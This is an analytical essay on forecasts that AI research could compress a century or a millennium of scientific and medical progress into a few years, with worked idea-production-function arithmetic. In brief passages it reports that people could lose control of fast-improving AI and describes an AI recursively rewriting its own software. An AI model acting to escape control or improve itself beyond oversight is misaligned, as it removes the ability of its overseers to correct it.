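# Whether AI That Compounds Its Own Progress Could Produce Millennia of Medical and Technological Advances in Years

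## What a thousand years of progress in a few years would mean

Compressed technological progress is the idea that AI able to do research could make discoveries within a few years that would otherwise take a century or even a millennium. Human researchers are scarce and take a long time to train, while a company can run as many copies of a capable AI system as its computers can support. If those copies also do the research that produces better AI, progress in AI could speed up sharply, which writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the rate of progress across many fields, from materials to medicine.

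MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Scientists would have discovered penicillin and the structure of DNA, and invented the digital computer and the contraceptive pill, by 1935. The same decade would have brought the atomic bomb, first tested about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and a Moon landing in mid-1929. Faster progress would bring weapons sooner as well as cures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that an intelligence explosion could bring AI's benefits dramatically sooner, but that AI's abilities could also grow faster than society can keep up with, and people could lose control of the systems altogether.

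The largest recent figures come from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a podcast interview released on 6 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) reported the claim that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, with computing power and slow-moving institutions as the limits. Altman's quoted words are looser. In Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), he says it is hard to form an intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or at what speed: "a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". In 凤凰网's edited Chinese transcript, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), the host, not Altman, talks of packing a thousand years of invention into one. The range is probably best read as a measure of Altman's uncertainty, and nobody in the conversation gives a basis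 for it.

### The acceleration factor

We can compare claims like these by their acceleration factor, which is the number of years the progress would take at the ordinary pace divided by the number of calendar years in which it happens.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, gave one of the more modest figures. He told an industry meeting in February 2026 that if AI can accelerate science, the world could have "the technology and the science of 2050" in 2030 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). OpenAI describes the same goal as an ambition. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has forecast the same pace for medicine. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a century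 may be an understatement. If so, a better comparison would be the whole of the last millennium, which produced the printing press, calculus, the steam engine and the scientific method.

| Claim | Years of progress | Calendar years | Acceleration factor | Calendar time per year of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weil's ambition, in Buntz | 25 | 5 | 5 | 73 days |
| Main forecast of MacAskill and Moorhouse | 100 | 10 | 10 | 37 days |
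| Their "understatement" footnote | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | under 4 days |
| Low end of Altman's range, in EconoTimes | 100 | 1 | 100 | under 4 days |
| High end of the same range | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | about 9 hours |

Two of these rows share a factor of 100, but they are different claims because the length of the window matters. A clinical trial that takes five years can finish within a ten-year window, and a second trial can build on its result. In a one-year window the first trial cannot finish, so whatever it would have shown has to be learned another way or stay unknown. A delay at the start also matters more in a shorter window. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort produces new technology, and they argue, reasonably, that this would postpone their decade of progress without cancelling it. A two-year lag would last longer than the entire period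 covered by a one-year forecast.

That does not make a thousand years of progress in ten years the easier target, since it also requires ten times as much discovery. Which of the two is harder depends on latency, the time an experiment takes from start to result, and on serial dependence, the need to finish one discovery before starting the next. The acceleration factor measures neither. It is also an average, so a decade with a factor of 10 could consist of seven ordinary years and three years of much faster progress.

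### Sixty years of the same idea

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, wrote in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer would set off "an explosive development in science". He thought this likely by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million. In 1965, in a version of the argument that people still quote, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

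Good described a loop but did not estimate how much progress it would produce. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, came closer to an estimate in 1993. He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would then follow within a century. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, later claimed that the twenty-first century would hold "20,000 years of progress", an average acceleration factor of 200.

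Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 comes from extrapolating a trend rather than from Good's loop. Under this trend, the "law of accelerating returns", each generation of tools helps build the next, so the milestones of history (and of biological evolution before it) come ever closer together. Becker recounts this history and objects to the chart behind the trend in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever* that shares its title with an essay by Amodei. On Becker's reading, the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. If that is right, the figure of 20,000 is unsupported, but Good's loop is unaffected because it never depended on the chart.

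The predicted dates have not held up well. Good's machine did not arrive by 1978, and Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. Some people close to the technology now say the wait is over. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 that it is evident the early stages of the singularity have begun (Clark 2026, published in *Import AI 477*). His reason is that AI has started to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own.

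### Three yardsticks for a year of progress

The numerator of the acceleration factor, "years of progress", needs a unit. Ideas have no natural unit, and the OECD notes that many studies fall back on metrics tied to particular technologies. Three kinds of measure are common, and they can give very different results for the same period.

Economists prefer to measure progress by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts US productivity growth by this measure at about 1.5% a year. At that rate, productivity multiplies by 4.4 in a century.

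Engineers are more likely to look at technical capability, meaning how well a device or method does its job. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 on, or 35% a year. At that rate, a 4.4-fold improvement, or a century's worth, takes a little over four years. By this measure, the chip industry kept up that pace for four decades while the economy around it grew at its usual rate. So a claim about acceleration has to compare each measure with its own past pace, because rapid progress in a field that has always moved quickly isn't evidence of acceleration.

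Capability and productivity grow at different rates, partly because productivity figures weight each technology by how much people spend on it. When a sector becomes far more productive but people don't want much more of what it makes, it shrinks as a share of the economy. This happened to farming, which now accounts for less than one per cent of American output.

For patients, the measure of progress is years of life gained or years free of disease. Bloom and colleagues calculated how many years of life each published clinical trial on cancer saved per 100,000 people. The figure fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006, and for breast cancer from around sixteen in the mid-1980s to less than one. It had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so in some fields discoveries seem to get easier for a while before they get harder. Even so, a large increase in medical research can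 evidently produce only a small increase in years of life.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say explicitly that their "century of progress in a decade" is an average over all fields, and that gains in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy work could produce it without any medical progress. The forecast therefore does not promise the end of cancer, which people tend to picture when they hear it. Altman makes a similar distinction. EconoTimes reports that a drug candidate AI finds within weeks would still have to pass through trials, manufacturing and approval. In the transcript on 凤凰网, Altman says he has no strong intuition about how much research slows down once it needs data from the physical world. His example there of the field that advanced most in 2026 is mathematics, which needs no laboratory.

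### The ordinary pace, and what keeps it going

The other half of the unit, "at the ordinary pace", contains the largest ambiguity in the subject, because that pace has depended on a growing number of people.

Bloom and colleagues established this by comparing research input with productivity growth. They measured input as an "effective number of researchers", calculated by dividing American investment in research and other intellectual products by the wages of college-educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, that number rose 23-fold, or about 4.3% a year. Productivity growth held roughly steady or, if anything, fell by somewhat less than half, so progress per researcher fell by a factor of 41. To keep growth where it is, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years.

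The aggregate figures are evidence against the idea that new fields make up for the decline of old ones, since they already include the new fields. Narrower case studies support the same conclusion. In the version of their paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, Bloom and colleagues report that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

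A sharper objection concerns how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. They count it as a percentage improvement, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. They partly concede the point, remarking that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection is strong for chips. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding vastly more transistors by the end. The objection is much weaker for the economy as a whole. Productivity roughly tripled over the period, and even measured in absolute terms, the gain per researcher fell more than tenfold.

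Economists summarise all this in a formula, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which in practice means productivity. S is research effort, the total thinking that people and AI apply to research, counted in equivalent human researchers. The constant α (alpha) converts effort into progress. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) describe two ways returns diminish.

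Lambda (λ) accounts for duplication, or "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time chase the same ideas, so doubling their number less than doubles their output whenever λ is below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, at which a hundredfold increase in effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold. Nobody knows the right value. Bloom and colleagues use 1 in their main results, partly because their measure of research effort already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers. There is also some reason to expect a higher λ for AI, because part of the apparent duplication among humans may come from later recruits being less able than the first, whereas all copies of an AI system are equally able.

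Beta (β) measures "fishing out", the tendency for new ideas to take more effort to find because people find the easy ones first. With β at 2.4, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use with their λ, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given research effort can produce to about a fifth. β varies enormously between fields. Bloom and colleagues, with λ at 1, estimate it at 3.4 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for chips, where a doubling of A lowers the growth rate a fixed team can produce by about 13%. That explains how chips could improve so fast for so long, and it suggests that adding a great many AI researchers would advance some fields much further than others.

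Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the formula the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones, and show that older growth theories are special cases of it. The evidence of Bloom and colleagues rules out the case where β is 0 and λ is 1. In that case, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth forever, and "a year of progress" would mean the same thing in any century.

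With β above zero, growth stays steady only if S keeps rising, and the steady growth rate equals λ times the growth rate of S, divided by β. If the research workforce grows 4% a year, this gives 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes the modern economy as a balance between a growing number of researchers and diminishing returns to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume this balance when they define a "century of progress" as what a hundred years would bring if the workforce kept growing at 4% a year.

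Someone else could equally mean a hundred years of work by today's number of researchers. The same formula, with the same λ, β and starting growth rate of 1.25%, shows how much the result depends on which definition is used.

| Years at the ordinary pace | Gain in A, workforce grows 4% a year | Gain in A, workforce stays constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | about 250,000-fold | 4.2-fold |

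The constant-workforce and growing-workforce baselines differ by a factor of two for a century of progress, but by much more for a millennium. A constant workforce would need a thousand years to achieve what a growing one achieves in about 115. Measured against a constant workforce, "a thousand years in ten" is therefore only slightly more than the century in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

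If "a thousand years of progress" means the output of a workforce that keeps growing, it could never have happened at the ordinary pace. A workforce that grows 4% a year for a thousand years ends up around 10^17 times its original size, whereas the human population grows about 1% a year and that rate is falling, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. The phrase can also refer more loosely to changes as large as those since the Middle Ages, which is a different quantity again, because most of those centuries had few researchers and moved slowly. Forecasters who predict millennia of progress in years seldom specify which meaning they intend, so an acceleration factor of 100 could stand for a very fast decade or for a world with no precedent.

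## The case for a century of progress in about a decade

Two works argue at length that AI could speed up progress about tenfold. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei starts from how discoveries happen in biology and gives reasons to believe that the field is short of talent. In a March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a count of how much thinking AI could add to research and supply arithmetic for the whole economy.

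### A country of geniuses

Amodei's forecast covers the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person could do working remotely, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment, and it can work alone on a task for weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

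Amodei takes a position between two views of how much such a country would achieve, both of which he rejects. One is that it would transform the world within days, which ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that it would add very little, because data and social institutions already limit the pace of progress. He borrows an idea from economics to work out what lies in between. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same.

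He lists five things that can hold a task back when intelligence is plentiful:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a vastly better computer could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
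- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thinks only physical laws are absolute limits. He thinks intelligence can, over time, find ways around much of the rest, for instance by inventing a cell-culture method that replaces an animal experiment. He therefore expects the limits to slow progress heavily at first and less as the years pass.

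### Does biology lack talent?

Amodei argues that AI could transform biology by acting as a virtual biologist that does the whole job, including choosing experiments, telling people or robots how to run them, and inventing new methods. Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field because, they say, it can analyse data but can't improve the data. Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind.

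Amodei's main claim is that major discoveries, usually broad tools for measuring or altering living things, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He estimates that the field produces about one a year. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, and he gives three reasons.

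Amodei's first reason is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than a long random search. This is some evidence for his view, but early success also brings money, equipment and good students, so some people would succeed repeatedly even if talent mattered less than he thinks. He offers no data to separate the two explanations.

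Amodei also argues that people could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. His example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, which he writes that biologists had known of since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see could edit genes. In 1987, biologists had found only a strange pattern of repeated DNA with no known purpose. They linked it to immunity in about 2005, when they matched the stretches between the repeats to the DNA of viruses, which had to be sequenced first. Experiments confirmed the link in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. For much of the 25 years, the obstacle was missing data, which Amodei himself lists as a limit. A cleverer reader of the same databases could probably have saved some of those years, but not all of them.

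Amodei's third reason is that successful projects often begin as cheap sidelines, so ingenuity seems to count for more than money. Genome sequencing, another of his examples, doesn't fit this well. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei, recounts that the US government began a 15-year plan to map the human genome in 1990. The price of sequencing one person's genome then fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 by 2021. Amodei also mentions discoveries that waited years for support from other scientists, as mRNA vaccines did. The discoverers already had the idea, so more ideas would not have helped them much, although an AI that does research cheaply would depend less on winning grants.

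McCarty agrees that broad tools matter but doubts that thinking is what's in short supply. Inventing such tools requires understanding cells, which requires experiments. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein inside a bacterium without trying it, and inserting DNA into cells takes up to a week. Yet one of McCarty's remedies, using faster-growing bacteria, supports Amodei, because it is an example of how better ideas could reduce some of the waiting. Laboratories copy DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that divides about every 20 minutes, while a species from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes. Bacteria that grew twice as fast could take a day or two off an experiment.

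The evidence makes it plausible that some major discoveries could have come sooner, but it doesn't establish a tenfold speedup, which Amodei presents as a guess. Making major discoveries ten times faster also wouldn't necessarily speed up all of biology tenfold. If they account for half of progress and nothing else speeds up, the whole field moves 5.5 times as fast, which gives 55 years of progress in a decade. Amodei gets a higher figure by assuming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries. He also thinks most of these discoveries are independent, so AI could pursue many at once.

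### The compressed 21st century

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

He expects that by the end of the period medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's, and cure most genetic and mental illness, and that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years. He says he has no rigorous method for the list, and parts of it go beyond the trends he cites. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a century, and the cut of 95% or more that he thinks possible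 would take almost 150 years. His lifespan forecast extends the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75, but that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, as he acknowledges, and not from slowing ageing.

Other readers found him too cautious. In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter sees no argument that AI would stop improving at about the level of the best humans. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says that AI probably will help build better AI, but that the gain will be smaller than people imagine because the other limits will still apply. Another comment questions whether anyone can be confident of that, since AI might put many times more thought into getting around those limits than civilisation has yet spent on any topic.

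### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to quantify that extra thought. Their forecast starts at research parity, when AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined. In 2025 they thought parity was likely within two decades. They expect the decade of rapid progress to begin soon after parity, whenever that comes.

As of March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with 4% for human researchers. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-3.5, and a little over two years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models was also growing 2.5-fold a year, so together the two trends allowed about 25 times as many copies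 to run each year as the year before.

Growth that fast would make the change abrupt. AI research effort equal to 1% of the human total would match that total in under a year and a half and be 25 times as large a year later.

The tenfold figure is probably too high as a measure of efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance has dropped 5- to 10-fold a year, but attributes this to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms. The 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes better hardware, so multiplying the two trends counts some of the same gains twice. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Dividing Thompson's range by 1.49 to remove this gain leaves 3.4- to 6.7-fold a year. Multiplying that by the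 growth in computing power would put the growth of AI research effort at 8- to 17-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also left out some gains from their 25-fold figure. Developers keep improving models after the main training run, and Anthropic informally estimated that this adds another threefold gain a year, which would raise the figure to 75-fold. Developers can also use better training to make each AI researcher smarter instead of running more copies.

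The hardware trends have held up since 2025. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show the computing power used to train frontier language models growing fivefold a year, slightly faster than the 4.5-fold in the paper. The total power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Capacity for running AI agents may be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

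Progress in algorithms is much harder to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that the computation needed to train a model of given performance falls 3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold. Direct comparisons of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) give a median of about 10-fold and a range of 2- to 400-fold, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at fixed performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The 25-fold estimate therefore combines a fairly solid hardware trend with a software figure that could be several times too high or too low.

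### From research effort to years of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to estimate how much progress research effort produces. They set λ to 0.75 to account for duplicated work and β to 2.4 to account for ideas becoming harder to find. Achieving an ordinary century's 3.5-fold gain in a decade requires growth of about 12.5% a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take 600 or 1,000 times the research effort, depending on which of two paths progress follows. On one path, progress jumps to ten times its normal rate on the first day and stays there. Because researchers duplicate each other's work, that jump takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the effort. Effort then has to keep rising, because researchers use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. Normal progress needs 4% more researchers each year, so progress at ten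 times the pace needs 40% more each year, which compounds to 1.4^10, or 29-fold, over ten years. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

An overnight jump of that size isn't realistic. If effort grows steadily, progress in the early years falls short of the target, so effort has to end up higher to compensate. It then needs to roughly double every year, which multiplies it by about 1,000 over ten years. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the calculation uses yearly steps. Solving the same equation continuously raises the requirement to about 2,700-fold.

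MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario easily exceeds either threshold. They assume that power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing when AI reaches research parity, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or 10 million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology would then advance about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. (The continuous solution gives 33-fold, or 280 years.) At one point they describe the conservative increase in research effort as ten billion-fold, but the growth rates in their table multiply out to 10 million.

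The scenario may be less conservative than it looks, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving after training runs stop growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains in its experiments depended heavily on scale. At small scales, a decade of better algorithms might raise efficiency only 20-fold, less than a decade of better hardware would. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models. If progress depends on rare changes like that one, and on ever larger training runs to exploit them, 2.5-fold a year is not a safe minimum. With no progress in algorithms, the scenario's growth in computing power would supply a 1,000-fold increase, which is roughly what the simple model requires and leaves no margin.

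### An allowance for laboratories and equipment

So far the model treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is too simple, and they sketch a correction in which research effort combines cognitive labour C with physical labour and equipment P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

They take the exponent of 0.7 from US figures, in which labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. If P doesn't grow, the initial jump to ten times the normal pace takes 3.73 times as much additional thinking as before. They round this up to ten and conclude that a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in AI research effort instead of 1,000-fold.

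The factor of 3.73 covers only the initial jump, so rounding it up to ten is less generous than it sounds. With P frozen, thinking must also grow about 43% faster in every later year. Over the whole decade, a 1,000-fold rise in S requires C to rise by 1,000^(1/0.7), or about 19,000-fold. That is still far below 10 million, so the conclusion holds. If physical inputs stayed frozen throughout, the conservative scenario would still produce about 170 years of progress.

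The form of the equation matters more than the exponent because it implies that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, although with diminishing returns. But if researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish, extra thinking may not help at all.

### Trammell's objection

The economist Phil Trammell raised a version of this problem with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who include it in a footnote. Some research tasks are easier to split among many workers than others. A growing number of AI researchers would take on the divisible tasks first. Each new batch would find less to do, and progress would eventually depend on experiments that have to happen one after another.

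To represent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace their formula with one in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

They set the constant θ (theta) and the units of S so that today's growth rate is 1.5% and a small increase in effort has the same effect as in the original formula. The two formulas therefore give similar results for small changes in effort but very different results for large ones. With λ at 0.75, every tenfold rise in effort multiplies the rate of progress by 5.6 in the original formula, but adds only 2.6 percentage points in the logarithmic one. Speeding progress up tenfold would take about 160,000 times as much effort under the logarithmic formula, compared with 21.5 times under the original.

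A 10 million-fold increase then raises the growth rate from 1.5% to 19.6%, about 13 times the ordinary rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this is somewhat more than the tenfold speed-up they need, but close enough to it that the case no longer seems clear. They also point out that the formula omits fishing out, and that including it weakens the case.

The objection is stronger than this comparison suggests, because progress reaches the 19.6% rate only at the end of the decade. As effort grows 10 million-fold over the ten years, the rate of progress rises linearly from 1 to 13 times normal. It averages 7 times normal, so the decade would contain about 70 years of progress rather than 100. The results below come from solving each version of the model continuously, with ordinary growth at 1.25% a year. In the aggressive scenario, AI speeds up its own improvement, and research effort grows 25-fold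 a year for the whole decade.

| Version of the model | Years of progress in a decade, conservative scenario | Years of progress in a decade, aggressive scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking is the only input | 280 | 660 |
| Physical inputs do not grow | 170 | 430 |
| Logarithmic returns, no fishing out | 70 | 130 |
| Logarithmic returns, β at 2.4 | 40 | 50 |

The last row is rough because economists estimated that β for the original formula, not a logarithmic one. But the choice between the two formulas matters far more than whether research effort grows 5-fold or 25-fold a year. Historical data can't show which formula holds after a 10 million-fold rise in research effort, because they cover only a 23-fold rise.

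In the main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this kind of worry in three ways. First, their century of progress is an average across fields, so fast-moving fields could make up for slow ones. This is a good answer for a field like mathematics, which requires little sequential laboratory work. Mathematicians are taking up AI quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4% in April. But rapid progress in a few fields may not add up to a century of economy-wide productivity growth.

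Their second answer is that people would use scarce equipment far better. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best ones and analysing the results. People would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories, and later to automate them with robots. This would ease a shortage of equipment but do less to shorten individual experiments.

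The third answer is that AI researchers would differ in kind from human ones. They could master many fields at once, or study one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. This bears most directly on Trammell's objection, because a better researcher might need fewer experiments in a row, while extra researchers of the same ability would still need just as many. Amodei makes a similar point about choosing experiments well, but he also expects that some rounds of experiments can't be eliminated. If waiting for results were the only limit, cutting the number of rounds by a third would make progress one and a half times as fast, raising the 70 years in the table to just over a century. With fishing out included, AI would have to eliminate more than half of the rounds to reach a century.

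## The case for millennia of progress in years

Most of the argument for a century of progress in a decade treats AI systems as additional human researchers. An acceleration factor of 100 or more depends on ways AI might differ from human researchers, such as thinking much faster, understanding things people can't, or inventing research methods that skip the slow steps. There also has to be a great deal left to discover.

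Few writers quantify this case. Amodei is an exception. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though he calls it "perhaps absurd-sounding". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes some of the boldest claims about automated researchers in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Yet he expects only a century of progress in less than a decade for science as a whole. The strongest case for millennia therefore has to rest on arguments first made for other conclusions.

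### Speed and copying

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines running a software copy of a human brain on fast hardware, in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces. At ten thousand times human speed, the copy could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years. But only the thinking speeds up, so to a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours, a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would seem to take more than four months to divide.

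Today's AI systems are far slower than Bostrom's example. Amodei estimates that they read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds, which is 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that larger models run more slowly while better chips speed them up, and that as of 2024 the two effects had roughly cancelled out. So a forecast of much higher speeds needs some reason for that balance to change.

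Aschenbrenner describes two ways to make automated researchers work faster. The first is better algorithms, which can speed up a model without making it less capable. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released about a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast and scored similarly on reasoning tests. The second is to run fewer copies at higher speed. By his estimate, a company that could run its automated researchers at about 5 times human speed could instead run a million of them at about 100 times. Soon after AI can automate AI research, he expects 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed and finishing a year's work in under four days.

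Copying also saves training time. A laboratory has to wait while each new scientist learns the work, but a company can teach one AI system and then copy it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate how cheap the copies could become even if AI stopped getting smarter. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They imagine a world where almost anyone could spend a few dollars on an AI run like the one behind OpenAI's 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

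Ten times the speed can be more useful than ten times the researchers. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. A fast mind can also build on its own earlier work, whereas parallel workers often duplicate each other's.

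The world has roughly ten million working researchers, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Aschenbrenner's 100 million would be ten times as many, and each would work 100 times as fast. If they all worked on science in general, rather than on AI as he describes, research effort would rise a thousandfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse usually allow for duplicated work by setting λ in the idea production function to 0.75, in which case progress would start at about 180 times the ordinary pace. If only the extra copies duplicate work and the extra speed does not, it would start at about 560 times the ordinary pace.

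Neither pace would last, because the researchers would quickly use up the easy ideas. If research effort stayed fixed at the new level, the first year would bring about 60 years of progress, or 95 if speeding researchers up doesn't make them duplicate each other's work. The first decade would bring only about 130 years of progress in the first case and 170 in the second. A millennium of progress in that time would require research effort to keep growing at an extraordinary rate.

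### Better minds and better methods

Running AI faster and making more copies of it produces more of the same kind of thinking. Much of the hope for even faster progress rests on better thinking, which large numbers of ordinary researchers might never match. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, and "the world". Kasparov won, although four world-class players suggested moves for the other side and tens of thousands of participants analysed them and voted. MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote Bostrom's argument that humans are probably close to the stupidest species that could start a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as we were able to. If so, we can infer little from the range of human ability about how good a scientist could be.

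Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks to human evolution for evidence that better minds aren't prohibitively hard to make. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take far longer than the step before it, as it should have if each improvement in intelligence took ten times as much evolution as the last. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also points out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Farming and science made people more productive, but their brains stayed much the same. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own mind.

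How quickly each improvement leads to the next matters a great deal, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but because some of these came only after a delay, the reaction took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that improves by rewriting its own software could advance much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, even if each improvement brings the same return. Yudkowsky means this only as an illustration, and whether the returns are high enough for such a loop is a separate question.

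The evolutionary argument bears on how hard it is to make better minds, but much less on how much better minds speed up discovery. People have had roughly their present brains for most of the last 300,000 years. Yet the world economy took 230,000 years to double when people lived by hunting, according to a table in *Situational Awareness* based on work by the economist Robin Hanson. Progress required larger populations, writing and tools. Yudkowsky himself describes the opposing view, in which millions of copies of the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one because the easy discoveries have already been made.

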